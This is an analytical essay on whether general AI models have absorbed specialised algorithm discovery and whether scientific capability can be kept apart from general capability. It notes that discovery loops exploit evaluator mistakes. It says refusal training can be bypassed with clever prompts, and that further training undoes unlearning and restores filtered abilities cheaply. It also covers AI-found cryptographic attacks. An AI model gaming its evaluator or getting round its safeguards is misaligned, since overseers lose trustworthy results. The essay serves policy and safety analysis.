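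The general model also lacked AlphaProof's guarantee of correctness, because it wrote its proofs in English and someone had to check them. DeepMind kept AlphaProof partly for that reason. In the work with Terence Tao, AlphaProof formalised a proof that Deep Think had written.

### One set of weights for many problems

The best argument that general models have absorbed specialised discovery is the range of problems the same models now work on. AlphaTensor's network can't be used to find sorting algorithms, or AlphaDev's to find ways of multiplying matrices, but AlphaEvolve needs only a suitable evaluator to take on a new problem, as Kohli told Sequoia Capital.

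A year after the launch, Novikov and colleagues described AlphaEvolve as "rapidly becoming a versatile, general-purpose system". Besides the results in computing and biology, they list better lower bounds for Ramsey numbers (a classic problem about unavoidable patterns in networks), models in neuroscience, results in microeconomics and methods of protecting users' privacy. The list comes from the company that sells the system, and many entries have no figures. Even read sceptically, though, it shows a far wider range than any of the specialised systems had.

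DeepMind and Google have since moved further towards agents that aren't limited to one kind of search. Teamwork, part of Google's Antigravity software, lets teams of agents collaborate and criticise one another's work for hours or days. Google (2026) reported on 31 August that teams running on Gemini 3.7 Flash had solved seven open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. The problems included Knuth's Cycles Conjecture, whose proofs ran to more than 40 pages and were verified in Lean.

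The same combination of model and software also did low-level programming. The agents wrote a simulator of a RISC-V processor that can start a small operating system, with a timing error of 0.71% compared with real hardware. They also contributed faster code to Eigen, a library for linear algebra, and to ParlayHash, a library for storing and looking up data. Insertions in ParlayHash became twice as fast, and it used 25% less memory. DeepMind had built AlphaDev for this kind of work, and AlphaDev produced a hash function that was added to Google's Abseil library. The tasks differ, so the results don't show which system is better, but nobody had to design a new network for ParlayHash.

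In November, Google Research's *Advancing science & engineering with Antigravity’s /teamwork* added chemistry and the engineering of machine-learning systems to the list. Google Research says that human experts took part in all of this work and that it is making the tools available outside the company.

Another agent product, Co-Scientist, proposes hypotheses for researchers to test. Google DeepMind (2026) describes it as a team of agents, built with Gemini, that generate, debate and refine ideas. Kohli told Sequoia Capital that the agents are all Gemini models with different prompts. Their first answer may be little better than Gemini's own, but it improves greatly over days of computation.

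ThetaEvolve and TTT-Discover are partial exceptions to the second claim, because they adjust a general model's weights for a single problem.

### The engineering that remains

The strongest argument that general models haven't absorbed specialised discovery is that they often write a specialised program to solve a problem rather than solving it themselves. To find the 4×4 scheme, for example, Gemini edited a numerical optimiser that was arguably as specialised as AlphaTensor and would be useless for scheduling jobs.

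On this view, general models have absorbed part of the programmer's job, while specialised software still carries out the search. But this doesn't hold in every case. OpenAI's model proved an upper bound of 9/4 on ω and then a matching lower bound, and according to the published account it did so without a specialised solver.

In the Sequoia Capital interview, Kohli gives much of the credit to the harness around the model, meaning the evaluator and the search procedure, and points out that people wrote AlphaEvolve's evaluator by hand. Some of this software is becoming general too. The title of Cognitive Revolution's interview with two DeepMind employees, *The Model Eats the Scaffolding*, suggests that models are taking over the work of the software around them, but the interview also reports that DeepMind now ships a full agent harness instead of a bare model. A harness like Teamwork counts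 against the idea that the model is enough by itself, but not against the third claim, because the same harness serves many problems.

Evaluators and specifications are harder to reuse. Lean helps because the same proof checker works for all of mathematics, but somebody still has to state the right theorem, as the work on quantum algorithms showed.

Other judgements are difficult to automate at all. Kohli's example is a choice between several new algorithms that perform equally well. A mathematician would prefer the most elegant one, but elegance has no precise definition that a program could apply. People could evaluate the candidates instead, but they could not score thousands of them accurately. In materials science, the evaluator may be a simulation, and if scientists don't fully trust it, they have to test the result in a laboratory.

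General models may take over more of the problem-specific work. DeepMind already has an assistant that drafts evaluators for AlphaEvolve, and in Co-Scientist, Gemini criticises and ranks its own proposals. Kohli suspects this works because Gemini is better at recognising a good idea than at producing one. But better models may also exploit evaluators more often, as the tests of Vesper suggested. For now, the problem-specific work has shrunk from redesigning a neural network to, in many mathematical cases, a few hours of preparation.

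### Where specialised systems still win

Specialised search remains competitive on small, well-understood problems. Flip-graph search beat AlphaEvolve on 6×6 matrices, and Zadeh's optimiser improved on the laser-method bound that AlphaEvolve had helped to set. Such methods can examine candidates much faster than a language model can write programs. But they are not competitive when progress requires a new theorem, as OpenAI's results on ω showed.

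In *Nature*, DeepMind's Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) describe a specialised system with a more ambitious target, the learning algorithm itself. They used it to discover a reinforcement learning rule, which determines how a program changes itself in response to rewards. Experts normally write such a rule as equations and decide in advance what the program should predict, such as the value of an action.

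The DeepMind system, DiscoRL, replaces those equations with a neural network called the meta-network. The search works as follows:

1. The meta-network starts with random weights, so at first it gives agents a random learning rule.
2. Many agents each play in their own environment and use the rule to update their behaviour. They also make extra predictions whose meaning nobody has fixed.
3. The system measures how well the agents do and calculates how to change the meta-network's weights so that they would do better.
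4. After many rounds, researchers freeze the rule and use it to train new agents on unfamiliar games.

Oh and colleagues discovered one version of their learning rule, Disco57, on 57 Atari games and tested it on two other collections of environments. They then added those collections to the training set to discover a second version, Disco103, and tested both versions on three more games, Crafter, NetHack and Sokoban. The rules beat or came close to the best existing ones on several benchmarks, and the search worked better with more varied environments. Some of the extra predictions anticipated useful things, such as large rewards.

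DiscoRL is a good counterexample to the fourth claim, because it appeared in the same year as AlphaEvolve and used no language model. It also had an advantage over AlphaEvolve's loop, because its calculation gives a direction of improvement for every weight in the meta-network, while an evaluator's score measures only how good a program is. However, DiscoRL produces a neural network, which is harder to read than a short piece of code.

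DeepMind has also used AlphaEvolve to find learning algorithms for games with several players and hidden information. One of them, VAD-CFR, outperformed leading methods (*Discovering Multi-Agent Learning Algorithms with LLMs*). The counterexample above involved different problems, so the two results don't show which approach is better. Goldie, Wang and colleagues complain of a severe lack of comparisons in this field in *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (2025).

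### When data are the constraint

DeepMind still builds narrow models for problems that depend on measurements. Hassabis told Manyika that the company looks for three things in a scientific problem: an enormous number of possible solutions, a clear objective, and enough data or a simulator that can generate more. Matrix multiplication needs no data because a program can check any scheme exactly, but no such program exists for checking what a mutation does inside a living cell.

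AlphaGenome, a DeepMind model that predicts the effects of changes to DNA, has to learn those effects from laboratory data. In September 2026 DeepMind used it to catalogue all 9 billion possible single-letter changes to the human genome, running the model along a reference genome and comparing each letter with the three alternatives. Fortune (2026) reports that each change comes with about 27,000 predictions on average. Google DeepMind's *AlphaGenome Atlas* (2026) offers the catalogue free for academic research.

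AlphaGenome is also limited by its data. It learned only from humans and mice, so it doesn't yet apply to other species, according to Scientific American, and it can miss real effects. A language model could write better code for training such a model, much as AlphaEvolve improved the DNA-sequencing model DeepConsensus, but couldn't supply the missing measurements.

Hassabis made a similar point about proteins in an interview transcribed by The Singju Post (2025). DeepMind's protein-structure model AlphaFold had about 150,000 known structures to learn from, which biologists had spent decades collecting. That was too little data to learn everything, so its designers built in known facts, such as that atoms can't overlap. AlphaFold could in theory have learned these facts, but it would then have learned less about other things. For whole cells, Hassabis thinks the data don't yet exist, because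 no technique he knows of can image a live cell in nanometre detail without destroying it.

### Where laboratories put their money

The comparison between general and specialised systems also reflects what companies chose to build. No published test has compared a leading general model with a specialised system that had the same staff and computing budget. Google can spread the cost of Gemini across products with billions of users, so scientists get most of its abilities without paying for them separately. The benefits within one field have to justify the whole cost of training a specialised network. Companies might therefore move to general models even if specialised ones would do better on each problem with equal funding.

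People inside the industry describe similar pressures. In a talk at the start-up investor Y Combinator, transcribed in StationLM's *How to Build the Future* (2026), Hassabis says that nobody has enough spare computing power to build two of the largest models with different attributes. The Decoder reports that Jerry Tworek, who helped to develop OpenAI's reasoning models and has since left, argues that fundamental research on continuous learning is no longer possible at a commercial company like OpenAI. Neither remark is about AlphaTensor or its successors, but they make it risky to conclude that the approach had reached its limits just because there is no newer AlphaTensor.

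### Hassabis, Kohli and Silver on one model or many

In the Singju Post interview, from September 2025, Hassabis said that DeepMind first builds hybrid systems, which combine learning with handcrafted parts. Once one works, the aim is to "upstream it into the learning component". His example is AlphaGo, which had some built-in knowledge of Go and learned from human games. Its successor AlphaZero dropped both and could learn other games as well.

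At Y Combinator in April 2026, he said he expected general models such as Gemini or Claude to call systems like AlphaFold as tools. He doubted that everything would end up in "one giant brain", because training Gemini on all the known proteins would probably harm its language skills. The general model might train the specialised tools itself.

These views are compatible if some abilities are worth moving into the general model and others aren't. Mathematical reasoning went into Gemini, while protein folding stayed outside it. *Demis Hassabis en el podcast Release Notes*, by Gallardo, quotes an August 2025 podcast in which Hassabis raised the same question about chess. A general model could learn to play well, or it could call a program such as Stockfish or AlphaZero. An obvious test is whether the ability helps with anything else, but that may be hard to determine. VideoToBlog reports that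 Kohli's team doesn't yet know how far training in mathematics improves a model's other skills.

Hassabis also thinks general models are absorbing methods from specialised systems. In the Y Combinator talk, he traced the step-by-step reasoning of today's leading models to ideas that AlphaGo pioneered, and said DeepMind was looking again at its older search techniques. If he is right, the line of work from AlphaGo to AlphaTensor has continued in some form since language models arrived.

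According to VideoToBlog, Kohli thinks general models are necessary but not sufficient, because scientists also need suitable data, ways of evaluating results and systems aimed at particular fields. This fits the emphasis on evaluators in the Sequoia Capital interview.

David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo and co-wrote the AlphaProof and DiscoRL papers, is taking a different approach. Fortune (2026) reported in January that he was leaving DeepMind to found a company, Ineffable Intelligence, and described him as a long-standing advocate of the view that only reinforcement learning can take AI beyond human knowledge. In an announcement by the chip maker NVIDIA, Silver says that researchers have "largely solved the easier problem of AI", which is to build systems that know what people already know.

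The company wants to build general systems that learn from experience, so Silver is not defending narrow ones. The disagreement is over whether general systems should start from human text. DiscoRL supports Silver's view that they shouldn't, because it found a better learning rule without using any human text. OpenAI's proof about ω is some evidence against a strong version of that view, but OpenAI hasn't disclosed how much of the model's ability came from reinforcement learning. AlphaProof used both human text and reinforcement learning, training on 300 billion tokens of text and code before reinforcement learning began.

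## Whether scientific capability can be kept apart from general capability

Someone who wants better algorithms may not want to speed up general AI. Now that general models do much of the discovering, it is less clear that anyone can have the first without the second. People can try to separate the two in three places:

- In training, a developer can build a system that has only the scientific capability.
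- In access, a developer with a general model can limit who uses it, or publish only the algorithms it finds.
- In effects, a funder can choose problems whose solutions don't themselves speed up general AI.

A project can achieve one of these kinds of separation without achieving another. AlphaTensor was completely separate in training, but its purpose was to speed up matrix multiplication, the operation on which AI training depends.

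### The case for separation and the case against

In *Differential Technology Development* (2022), Sandbrink and colleagues advise governments and funders to influence the order in which technologies arrive. A helpful technology can make a dangerous one safer, defend against it, or replace it, as low-emission energy replaces coal. In these terms, a narrow system for finding algorithms is a substitute for a general model. It only has to be good enough for people to accept it instead, even if the general model is better.

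Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre, two physicists at the Future of Life Institute, argue for "tool AI". In a 2024 essay, *The Hopium Wars*, Tegmark uses the term for AI that people can control and that helps them achieve specific goals. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Aguirre says the danger comes from systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. He would allow powerful systems that lack at least one of these, and proposes capping the computation used to train any model at 10²⁷ operations.

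*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, proposes a "Scientist AI" that separates understanding from acting. It would have a world model that generates theories to explain observations and an inference machine that uses those theories to answer questions. Both would indicate how uncertain their outputs are. The system would have no goals of its own, but it could still have as much scientific knowledge as any general model.

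Many people who build discovery systems think that breadth produces the results. Pushmeet Kohli considers general models necessary but not sufficient for science. Novikov and colleagues expect the next breakthroughs to come from "algorithms that can learn, evolve and optimize themselves". The argument is that hard problems are often solved with a technique from a distant field. Nobody knows in advance which field that will be, so a model trained on one subject is likely to miss the technique.

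These positions are closer than they first appear, because Tegmark, Aguirre and Bengio object mainly to systems that people can't control or that pursue their own goals, and none of them needs to object to a model with wide scientific knowledge. Algorithm discovery gives Bengio's approach some support, because FunSearch's language model only completed a function when prompted. But the loop around the model pursues a goal, a higher score, and such loops exploit mistakes in the evaluator. Newer systems also give the model more freedom to act, and Vesper's success with agents that test their own programs suggests that this helps. A developer who only let the model answer questions would probably now get worse results.

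### Separation in training

AlphaTensor, AlphaDev and flip graphs all found new algorithms without any general capability, so separation in training is clearly possible for some problems.

Small language models are an intermediate case, since they are general but much weaker than the leading models. Some, including a version of Qwen3 with 8 billion parameters, have matched AlphaEvolve on problems such as circle packing when run in a good harness. Alibaba, which makes Qwen3, reports training the family on about 36 trillion tokens. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, training the 8-billion-parameter model took about 1.7 × 10²⁴ operations. Aguirre's cap is nearly 600 times higher, so a ban on the largest models would barely affect this kind of discovery.

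Separating scientific from general capability in training has a much weaker record where progress needs a new theorem. No specialised system or small model has produced anything comparable to OpenAI's proof that ω is 9/4. Full generality may not have been necessary for that proof, since a model trained only on mathematics and code might have managed it, but nobody has published a test of this.

A narrow system isn't necessarily safe either. The AI Security Institute's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) points out that specialised biology models are usually small and open to download, which makes them easy to share and modify. A protein model can't write software or deceive anybody, but its one skill may be the one a weapons developer lacks. Tegmark's definition of tool AI is a poor fit for this case, because a tool under its user's full control can still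 serve a harmful goal.

General models are meanwhile learning from specialised data. Tu (2026), in *Claude was trained on protein sequences at scale*, gave language models the start of little-studied bacterial proteins and asked for the next amino acid. Claude Fable 5.2 beat every open protein model it was compared with, and Claude Opus 5.5 matched one with 10 billion parameters. The other companies' language models showed no sign of this ability, and the Claude models lost it when Tu shuffled the sequences. Tu concludes that Anthropic trained its latest models on large numbers of protein sequences.

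This is one person's test of one skill, and it doesn't show that Claude can replace a protein model in research. But it counts against Hassabis's expectation that putting all the known proteins into a general model would damage its language skills. If Tu is right, developers may choose to combine scientific and general capability even where a separate model would work.

### Separation in access

A laboratory can withhold its general model and sell only the discovery service. Google offered AlphaEvolve as a service in a private preview, but the preview restricted access to the harness alone. Google sells Gemini separately, and outsiders built their own versions of the harness from DeepMind's paper.

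Anthropic restricts the model as well. According to DeepLearning.AI's *Behold Mythos!*, the company says Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 have matching capabilities, but only Fable, which has extra safeguards, is open to the public. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* page describes the newest version as the company's most capable model for cybersecurity and life sciences, available to vetted organisations. The page also mentions export controls on Mythos 5, since lifted, so governments can impose this kind of separation too. OpenAI took a similar approach in September 2026. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that the company would at first limit the strongest cyber abilities of its Astra model to trusted testers.

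Such restrictions can be fairly specific. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), Claude Opus 5 will help any user look for vulnerabilities in source code, which is mostly defensive work, but refuses to look for them in compiled programs, which attackers do more often. The underlying ability is the same in both cases, so the distinction depends entirely on the safeguards.

Publishing only the discovered algorithm separates scientific capability from general capability more cleanly, because nobody can turn AlphaDev's sorting routine or a 48-multiplication scheme into anything more general.

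*Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (Gorantala, Tong and colleagues, 2026) describes a protective use of AlphaEvolve. Fully homomorphic encryption lets a server compute on data without decrypting it, so a hospital could use a cloud service without revealing its patients' records. But it needs between 100 and 100,000 times the resources of ordinary computation. In 24 hours on 100 TPUs, AlphaEvolve found faster code for existing methods. The time for one central operation fell from 10 milliseconds to 4, and two other operations became 1.18 and 1.31 times as fast.

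The evaluator rejected code that gave wrong answers or weakened the encryption below a standard level of security, and a programmer reviews the best version before adding it to the library. The gain is small compared with the remaining overhead. Still, this is defensive differential technology development, and people can use the library without access to Gemini.

Publication does not limit what the laboratory does with its own model. Competitors also learn from it what is possible, which helped Kauers and Moosbauer match AlphaTensor's 4×4 record.

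General models may also weaken access controls on specialised ones. Some developers of biological AI tools publish only part of their methods, data or design, sometimes to prevent misuse. The AI Security Institute's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) introduces a test of whether general agents can recreate such tools from limited public information. The institute expects agents to improve at this, which would make withholding the original tools less useful.

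### Separation in effects

Whether a discovery speeds up general AI depends on the problem, and hardly at all on whether the system that solved it was specialised.

| Discovery | System | Effect on general AI |
|---|---|---|
| Larger cap sets | General code model | None apparent |
| Short sorting routines | Specialised | Slight, through faster software of every kind |
| Matrix schemes timed on AI chips | Specialised | Direct in its aim, little in practice |
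| Job scheduling at Google | General | Frees computing power that Google can use for AI |
| Tile sizes for Gemini's training code | General | A 1% cut in training time |
| ω = 9/4 | General within mathematics | None in practice, because the constants are enormous |
| Faster homomorphic encryption | General | None direct |

Programmers did not widely adopt the schemes that AlphaTensor tuned for AI chips, for reasons unrelated to the system's narrowness. If they had, a completely narrow system would have accelerated general AI.

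Specialised systems can improve general models through their methods and data, even when their algorithms don't. DeepMind drew on AlphaProof's methods and data when it built Gemini Deep Think, so someone who funds a narrow theorem prover may end up paying for part of the next general model. Specialised work can also help make advanced AI safer. Novikov and colleagues list safety measures for advanced AI models among AlphaEvolve's uses, but they give no details.

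### Taking abilities out of a general model

A developer could also start with a general design and leave certain abilities out. Refusal training and output filters leave the ability in the model, where users can often reach it with clever prompts or further training. Unlearning is meant to remove an ability from a trained model, but Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, note that a few steps of further training can undo current unlearning methods. They favour filtering the relevant text out of the training data so that the model never learns from it.

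Rathi and Radford tried to train models that were capable in biology but not in medicine, with medicine standing in for a dangerous subject. They used a small classifier to mark medical words and phrases in the training text, then either prevented the models from learning from the marked tokens or replaced each with a blank. With blanks, the largest model, which had 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as a model trained on unfiltered text with one seven-thousandth of the computation. Deleting whole documents was far less effective, equivalent to reducing computation by a factor of about 30.

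The filtered models scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions. They got slightly worse at biology and not noticeably worse at other subjects. Restoring their medical ability by further training took 13 times as much text as it took for models treated with a leading unlearning method. Filtering was more effective in larger models, which is encouraging, but the largest had 1.8 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

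*Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that filtering training data made a 6.9-billion-parameter model resistant to up to 10,000 steps of hostile training on 305 million tokens. But Rathi and Radford point out that such filtering doesn't protect against an attacker who supplies the missing information in the prompt. A model that can search the web might also find that information unaided.

Filtering also requires a separate training run for every version of the model. Two projects instead confine certain knowledge to a removable part of one model. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) reserved some parameters for biology while training a model on Wikipedia. Deleting those parameters gave a better balance than filtering between forgetting biology and keeping other knowledge.

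In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) added four small modules to a model, for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Training on a virology paper always updates the virology module but only sometimes updates the shared core, so most of the specialised knowledge collects in the module. A provider can then switch modules on or off for each customer. One such model with 800 million parameters performed about as well as five models trained on separately filtered data, using a fifth of the total training computation.

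The modules helped most when labels were missing. With only half of the specialised text labelled, the model with its modules off did as well on the removed subjects as an ordinary model 60% of the way through training. With filtering, the figure was 85%. Even at 60%, the model still knew a good deal about those subjects, though the gap widened in larger models, up to 5 billion parameters. Roland and colleagues haven't tested whether the separation survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant.

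Removal was much less durable in specialised models. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues removed viral proteins from the training data of models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters. The models became worse at predicting viral proteins, especially those of viruses that infect humans, but stayed good at predicting other proteins. Further training on the missing families restored the lost performance and cost only about $80 in chip time, even for the largest model.

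This is consistent with the results on language models. For both language and protein models, attacks on filtered models take more compute as the models get larger, but protein models are so small that even fully restoring the filtered capability takes little. Filtering is therefore weakest on small specialised models that anyone can download, which are also the models where separation in training works best.

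### Whether anyone could remove algorithm discovery

These experiments removed subjects such as medicine, whereas finding algorithms is closer to a skill. Rathi and Radford acknowledge that their classifier picks out text related to medical knowledge, which isn't quite the same as the text that makes a model capable. Roland and colleagues warn that it may be impossible for any method to separate abilities that overlap heavily.

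Their Lisp module is the closest existing test, but it isolates very little because the core still learned from code in many other languages. A model that can program well in those languages could probably learn Lisp from a manual in its prompt.

A developer probably couldn't remove algorithm discovery from a model without also removing general coding ability, though none of these experiments has tried it. Deleting papers on tensor decomposition from the training data would probably not be enough, because AlphaEvolve's users can put such papers in the prompt, and FunSearch's model needed almost no knowledge of its problems. The program that found the 4×4 scheme used mostly ordinary machine-learning techniques. These systems rely on the model's ability to read a program and write a better one. Removing that ability would also remove debugging and optimisation, which are much of what programmers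 want from a coding model.

Removing unrelated knowledge while keeping code and mathematics looks more promising. A team that wants faster algorithms doesn't need a model that knows virology, for example. The model would still be general in most respects, but it could do harm in fewer ways.

Cybersecurity illustrates how hard it is to separate skills close to programming from general capability. ITPro reports that Anthropic "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" Claude Opus 4.7's cyber abilities during training. According to the blogger thezvi in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, the model's cyber ability was similar to Opus 4.6's, but it was otherwise more capable. This is consistent with the attempt having partly worked, but it is hard to be sure without comparing the model to a version trained without those efforts.

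Anthropic did not train Opus 5, released in July 2026, specifically for cyber tasks, and attributes its skill at them to general progress. Quartz (2026) reports that it found vulnerabilities in 79.4% of one set of tests, almost the same as Mythos 5's 80%, but turned them into working attacks in only 4 challenges, compared with 13 for Mythos 5. Finding a flaw is close to ordinary debugging, so this skill plausibly improved along with programming ability. Opus 5 might be worse at exploiting flaws because it lacked cyber-specific training, or just because it is a weaker model.

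### Cryptography as a test of dual use

An attack on a cipher is an algorithm, and cryptographers compare attacks by the number of operations they need. Code-breaking is therefore a form of algorithm discovery. Encryption is safe only while certain mathematical problems remain slow to solve, and a model that is good at finding faster algorithms may find them for those problems too.

In July 2026 Anthropic published an attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. As Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) explains, an international team that included its own researchers had developed the scheme. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard and had survived two years of expert review. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) gives these results:

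| | Result |
|---|---|
| Model | Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher |
| Time to find, develop and verify the attack | About 60 hours |
| Cost at list prices | About $100,000 |
| Effect | Halves the effective key size |
| Estimated work to break the smallest version | Reduced from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸ |
| Systems affected | None, because nobody had deployed HAWK |

The reduction for the smallest version is a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions remain impractical to attack, but they would need keys twice as long to provide the security their designers intended, which removes much of HAWK's appeal. The researcher had a background in theoretical computer science but wasn't an expert in this branch of cryptography.

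Anthropic also reported a faster attack on a weakened form of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type, covering 7 of the cipher's 10 rounds. The attack is 200 to 800 times as fast as earlier ones but still far too slow to use. This result is harder to check than the HAWK attack, which anyone can run to see whether it works, as the cryptographer Matthew Green observes in Cryptography Engineering's *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026). Two researchers at Anthropic needed nearly a month to be confident of the AES result, which the model had produced in a week.

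Both results support the view that general capability drives discovery. Anthropic's researchers connect the results to the models' recent successes in pure mathematics, and say that a year earlier language models couldn't break even the simplest ciphers. The results include no comparison with a similar specialised system, so they can't show whether a narrower model would have been enough.

The HAWK attack helped defenders because it exposed the weakness before anyone relied on the scheme. Willison (2026) quotes Green's argument that the timing is unusually good because the world is already moving to new algorithms to protect against quantum computers. Intense testing now could expose weak candidates or justify trust in strong ones.

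On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) disclosed in a joint statement with OpenAI that tests of unreleased models had exposed flaws in certain cryptographic methods on which internet security relies. Each company made its discovery independently. The flaws are mathematical, so fixing software bugs won't remove them. The companies say the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and don't affect the new US post-quantum standards. They reported the weaknesses to the US government and plan to move their own systems to those standards by the first half of 2027, instead of several years later.

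The companies don't name any algorithms. *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* (Ma, 2026) quotes Matthew Prince, head of the internet company Cloudflare, who had received a briefing. Prince advised organisations to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves, the methods behind secure web traffic and online banking, could be at risk. His advice is a precaution and doesn't confirm that either method is broken.

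Anthropic and OpenAI responded by limiting access to the capability. They restricted who can see the findings, tightened security around their most capable models, and withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They are also adding safeguards to both commercial and internal models to stop them from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. The statement doesn't mention removing the ability from the models. Removing it would probably be difficult without harming their mathematical ability, and the companies want to keep testing cryptography themselves.

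HAWK's designers learned of the attack in June, and Anthropic published it in full in July. In December the companies published no technical details. The two cases involved much the same skill, but millions of people depend on the cryptography in the later findings. Sandbrink and colleagues' emphasis on timing fits this case well, because the protective technology already exists and the danger depends on whether organisations adopt it before someone else finds the same weaknesses. The announcement may help others find them slightly sooner by revealing that there is something to find, but without it few organisations would have hurried.

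### Choices for a funder or government

A funder or government that wants the science without the general model has several options.

| Option | What it can expect | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Specialised search or small open models | Better schemes, packings, circuits and schedules, wherever a program can score them | Most new theorems, and quick moves to unfamiliar problems |
| Finished algorithms from a laboratory with a general model | Nearly everything such models can discover | Any claim to be slowing general AI, since the money helps to pay for it |
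| A general model with some subjects removed | Most scientific uses, with less risk from the missing subjects | Legitimate work on those subjects, and protection against skills close to coding |
| Vetted access to a full model | The full range of results | Independence from the company, and certainty that its safeguards will hold |

Specialised search and small models are cheap to run, so the main expense would be experts' time. A funder with a fixed list of well-defined problems might lose very little by insisting on these methods.

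The funder would also have to choose problems by their effects. A rule against work on AI chips, training code and large matrix products would have excluded part of AlphaTensor, even though it was a narrow system, but allowed the work on homomorphic encryption, which used Gemini, a general model. Evaluators and proof libraries are harder to classify, because developers can use them both to check discoveries and to train general models.

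The narrow option has greater drawbacks for security. A government without access to the strongest general models would find it harder to test its own cryptography, while foreign laboratories and criminals might face no such restriction. It could rely on companies to report what they find, as the US government did in December, but then the general models would still exist. Doing without them altogether would require an agreement that also bound other countries' laboratories, and its members would have to accept slower progress on problems like ω, where narrow systems have so far produced much weaker results than general ones.
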